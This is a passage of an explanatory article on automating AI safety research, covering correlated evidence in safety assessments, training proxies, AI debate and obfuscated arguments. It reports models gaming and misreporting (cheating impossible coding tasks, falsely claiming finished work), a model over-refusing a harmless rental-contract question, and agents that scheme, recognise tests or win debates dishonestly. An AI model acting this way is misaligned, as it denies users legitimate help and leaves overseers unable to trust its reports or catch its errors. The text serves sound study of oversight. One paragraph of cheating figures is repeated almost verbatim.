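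Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about a wrong assessment that convinces everyone, including the agents that wrote it. They set aside the possibilities that a scheming agent sabotages the research and that the team finds no way to align the next agent, in which case it would at least know that it had failed.

### Tasks that people judge badly

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, are crisp, which means that success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criterion for success, although people may still judge them well. For example, people recognise a bus in a picture, though few could define exactly what makes it a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted without good evidence that light travels through an invisible medium, the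 aether.

Safety research is full of such tasks because, as Carlsmith also argued, researchers can't safely give an agent a real chance to do serious harm. They study substitutes instead, such as honesty tests, probes and weaker models trained to misbehave, and someone must then judge what the results imply about the real agent. Even tasks that look well defined involve judgement. For example, an agent testing another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation and how to interpret what the model does.

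Physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Repeated testing corrects bad judgement well in physics and less well in psychology. A mistaken safety assessment might go uncorrected until an agent has been released and caused harm.

Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80, and training eliminates 76 of those 80. Reviewers now catch only 4 of the remaining 24, so their detection rate has fallen from 80% to 17%, but they still miss the same 20 errors. Training does further damage only if it also turns visible errors into hidden ones, or if finding fewer errors makes reviewers overconfident.

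Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming under the file name scheming_test.py, where the model taking the test can see it. Models can recognise an author from subtle clues in a text, so they could also recognise a test from clues that reviewers wouldn't check for. Reviewers would also have far more work to read, some of it perhaps based on concepts that people can't follow. People devised performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure of success that agents have already learned to raise, but agents might eventually invent their own measures. A flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that relied on it.

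Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often people and agents make undetected errors in safety research, so the comparison remains a prediction. AI reviewers might catch mistakes that people miss. But a reviewer with the same weights and training data as the AI researcher is likely to share some of its blind spots.

### Ten results and one assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study it cites is sound. Suppose Agent N writes ten papers, each reporting a test that Agent N+1 passed. Before reading them, a reviewer thinks Agent N+1 is as likely to be scheming as not. Each result is three times as likely if it isn't scheming as if it is. If the results are independent, the reviewer can multiply the odds:

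$$\frac{1}{1}\times 3^{10} = \frac{59{,}049}{1}$$

The chance of scheming falls to about 0.002%. But if the ten papers in effect repeat one test, the last nine add no evidence. The odds against scheming are then only 3:1, which leaves a 25% chance of it.

Research papers usually fall somewhere between these extremes. The example in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* is a set of papers that all assume the persona selection model, a theory in which an AI's behaviour comes from a character it has learned to play. To see the effect, let q be the probability that the shared assumption is true. Suppose that a safe agent always passes, that a scheming agent passes each test with probability 1/3 if the assumption is true, and that it passes every test if the assumption is false. After n passes, the odds that the agent is safe are

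$$\frac{1}{q\cdot 3^{-n} + (1-q)}$$

to 1. With q = 0.9 and ten papers, that is about 10:1, or a 9% chance of scheming. A hundred more papers of the same kind would hardly change it, because the odds can never exceed 1/(1 − q). A team that wanted odds of 1,000:1 from such papers would have to be more than 99.9% sure of the assumption. It would do better to look for a test that doesn't depend on it.

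This assumes that the team knows what the papers have in common. Two papers that use the same interpretability technique are easy to link, but researchers may not notice a bias that all their agents got from a shared reward model. Checking papers two at a time isn't enough either, for the reason given in the four-sided die example in the discussion of imitative generalisation. The links can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns gradient hacking (influencing how training changes it), every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at the same time.

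One response is to base the assessment on a few key papers, so that people have fewer dependencies between pieces of evidence to work out. But if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Engineers who write safety cases for other complex systems have proposed mapping these dependencies with Bayesian belief networks, and Bowkis and colleagues think such techniques might help. However, a network can include a shared assumption only if somebody has noticed it.

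### Training on a substitute task

Human approval is a poor training signal for these tasks, so developers could train agents on something easier to score. Bowkis and colleagues call this easier substitute the "training proxy" and the work people want done the "true task". In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that predicts those results well may have learned a good deal about why models behave as they do. But if the tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent may have learned only what makes models pass them.

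For the training to carry over, three claims have to be true.

1. An agent's performance on the proxy reliably indicates its performance on the true task.
2. This remains so when the agent moves from training to deployment.
3. The agent's performance itself survives that move.

Bowkis and colleagues group the last two together because both concern distribution shift. They worry less about these than about whether the proxy tracks the true task at all, because promising methods exist for maintaining performance under distribution shift, such as online learning (continued training on the data the agent encounters in use).

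That reason is stronger for the third claim than for the second. Suppose honesty tests work on today's models, but later models recognise the tests and behave well during them. An agent that keeps training on new results will learn to predict a pass almost every time. Its score on the proxy will stay excellent even though the tests no longer measure honesty, and online learning won't reveal the problem. Christiano's argument for retraining also applied only where no single decision matters much, and the decision to release a much more capable agent matters a lot.

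Developers could check a proxy by understanding generalisation well enough to predict when a skill will transfer, which is close to what ARC hopes to achieve with its mechanical explanations. They could also get better at judging the true task, at least often enough to see whether the proxy works.

### Amodei's optimism and Irving's doubts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long been more hopeful about generalisation than Irving. In a 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Irving recalls that they sketched their disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. He says Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to generalise to good behaviour as developers scaled it up. Bowkis and colleagues also cite a 2026 interview with Amodei for the related idea that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will improve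 performance on other tasks.

Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, which seems to support Amodei. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing fairly reliably, so models could have learned it from direct feedback. The experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base described earlier partly fit both views, since training on mathematics improved the model's conversation, but much less than training on conversation did.

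Irving's main doubt is that all the available evidence comes from models that people can still supervise. He expects a change once models exceed human ability, one that researchers can't predict from existing data. He gives the example of Sparrow, a model that DeepMind trained in about 2022 mostly to answer factual questions. Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. After the team trained it on some poetry, it would readily write extremely racist poems while still answering factual questions acceptably.

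Irving's interviewer objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that a much more capable one would surely apply the same standard to poems. Irving answered that Claude Fable had recently refused to help him with a question about his rental contract because it mistook the question for a cyberattack. In these anecdotes, Sparrow was too permissive and Claude Fable was too cautious. Both faults were easy to spot. Anyone can recognise a racist poem, for example, but the same failure in a safety assessment could go unnoticed.

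Later experiments have had mixed results. Anthropic found that training a model to give ethical advice also reduced blackmail, while OpenAI found little benefit from stories about well-behaved AIs. Irving, too, sees some hope in results of this kind. Human traits tend to cluster, and models seem to have learned the clusters from human text, so training on one good trait can bring others with it. He doesn't know whether the clusters would survive heavy training or still mean the same thing in a superintelligence.

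Another of Irving's examples concerns the strength of the training signal. A Go program trained for long enough against a fixed, weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, but it loses badly to a strong one. Irving noticed the same effect in his own game when he played too many weak opponents. A research agent trained against reviewers of fixed ability might similarly learn to write papers that those reviewers accept.

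AI companies hope to avoid this by having models help to supervise their own training, so that the supervision improves as the models do. Irving grants that a perfectly aligned superintelligence could probably supervise its earlier selves well, even with today's algorithms. But the supervision has to begin with weaker models. The process moves towards good behaviour if each generation corrects more flaws than it adds, but flaws accumulate if it adds more. Nobody yet knows how close to good behaviour the first models must be for this to work.

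Irving nevertheless thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years. He thinks that by collecting huge amounts of data, companies can train models to do work that is harder and harder to check, without relying much on generalisation. This is compatible with his doubts about safety research. A company that uses an AI to plan its business eventually learns whether the plans made money, but it has no safe way to collect examples of superintelligent agents that fooled their assessors.

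Eliezer Yudkowsky is more pessimistic than Irving, whom he debated at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by taking turns to state beliefs and signal how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond present human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Irving had a practical stake in the answer, since he had left the government institute to become chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on the problem.

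### Debate between AI systems

The main alternative to trusting generalisation is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. People who don't understand the science can't give useful feedback on the report without help.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, another talk, traces one such method to *AI safety via debate*, a paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question in front of a human judge who doesn't know the answer. They take turns making arguments and attacking each other's. The judge then picks a winner, which training rewards. The hope is that telling the truth is the best way to win, because an opponent can expose a lie.

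A debate can also save the judge a lot of work. Suppose a debater claims that 1,000 numbers add up to a certain total. The opponent disagrees and asks for ten subtotals of 100 numbers each. If the total is wrong, either the subtotals don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one, asks for its ten parts, and then picks again. After three rounds the judge has to look up only one of the original numbers. Irving describes debate as a quick way to evaluate a computation that would otherwise require somebody to follow every branch.

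The short cut can't be more reliable than the complete check. If the judge systematically misreads certain entries, checking all 1,000 would also give a wrong total, and a debater could exploit the misreading. In safety research, the last step may be a question on which experts disagree, such as how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to Agent N+1. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up a problem still helps if people judge the parts better than they would judge the whole, but whether they do in safety research is an open question. Irving is particularly concerned that many organisations plan to use these methods for automated safety research, where "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

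### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Researchers at OpenAI found another weakness of debate when Beth Barnes had people argue about the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found several ways a dishonest debater could win and changed the rules to block them. She could not block one of them, in which the dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake, and neither debater knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could say only that something must be wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

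Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it is flawed but nobody can locate the flaw. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, an honest debater who picks a step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because some have none. Irving expects the problem to affect other forms of scalable oversight, since models may be much better at supporting a claim than at finding the evidence that refutes it.

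In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) changed the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. A prover makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims that together support it.
2. An estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
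4. The debate continues on that claim, and so on down to something the judge can check.

The estimator can give every step of the 1,000-step argument a 99.9% probability of being true, as expected if a single unknown step is false. The prover can win only by showing that one of these estimates is wrong. If the prover also doesn't know where the flaw is, it has no good step to pick. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

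The most important condition is stability, which requires that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A sound 1,000-step argument fails this condition, because the judge could hardly distinguish steps that are 100% certain from those that are 99.9% certain. An honest prover would need a more stable argument, perhaps one with several independent lines of evidence. Safety assessments may lack such independent lines if their evidence rests on shared assumptions.

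The prover must also be able to answer the smaller claims correctly, so the method can't produce an answer that the model doesn't have. The prover and estimator also need the same heuristics, so in practice they should be the same model or similar models. Irving acknowledges that a much stronger prover could use arguments that the estimator has no defence against.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) say that before debate could provide a sound training signal, a developer would need a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that the model explores a wide enough range of behaviour in training. A year later, Bowkis and colleagues still thought that no existing protocol dealt satisfactorily with correlated evidence. Debate was designed to break a claim into a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to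 combine probabilities that depend on one another.

Experiments haven't settled how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are for AI debaters. Irving considers most of the later studies too weak to detect the problem. He also says current models lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges, whereas people can argue for hours, so tests on these models may reveal little about debates between superintelligent ones.

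Resolution plans to rely heavily on mathematical theory, partly because agents can prove theorems and a computer can check the proofs. This turns some of the research into crisp tasks. People would still have to judge whether the theorem as stated matches what they meant, as with the Riemann hypothesis, and whether its assumptions describe a real AI system, which a proof assistant can't check.

### Errors and cheating that testers have caught

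Agents already make many mistakes in complex research. Bowkis and colleagues list convincing but false mathematical proofs, incomplete work that models oversell, and reward hacking. These faults seem to get worse as tasks get harder.

The extreme case is a coding task that is impossible to complete. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports on how two models from earlier in 2026 behaved on such tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Because no honest solution existed, these rates don't measure how often either model would cheat in ordinary research.

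Outright cheating seems to have become rarer in some of the best models. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports on two models from earlier in 2026 that were tested on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished in 29% of samples. In December, Gray Swan, a security company, published cheating rates across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Other models still cheated in about half of runs or more, including Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Comparing the two sets of figures doesn't measure progress precisely, because the earlier tasks couldn't be completed honestly.

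An agent that never cheats can still draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment, so a low cheating rate wouldn't make an agent's safety research reliable. The measured rate may also be too low, because testers can count only the cheating they recognise.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test agents on problems closer to safety research. Researchers could use projects completed after a model's training data ends, so that the outcomes are known but not in the data. They could also have non-experts supervise work that experts can mark, or ask agents to forecast groups of related events. An agent that predicts ten regional elections, for instance, should account for the fact that a polling error in one region probably affects the others. An agent could pass that test and still fail to account for an assumption that all its own safety research depends on.
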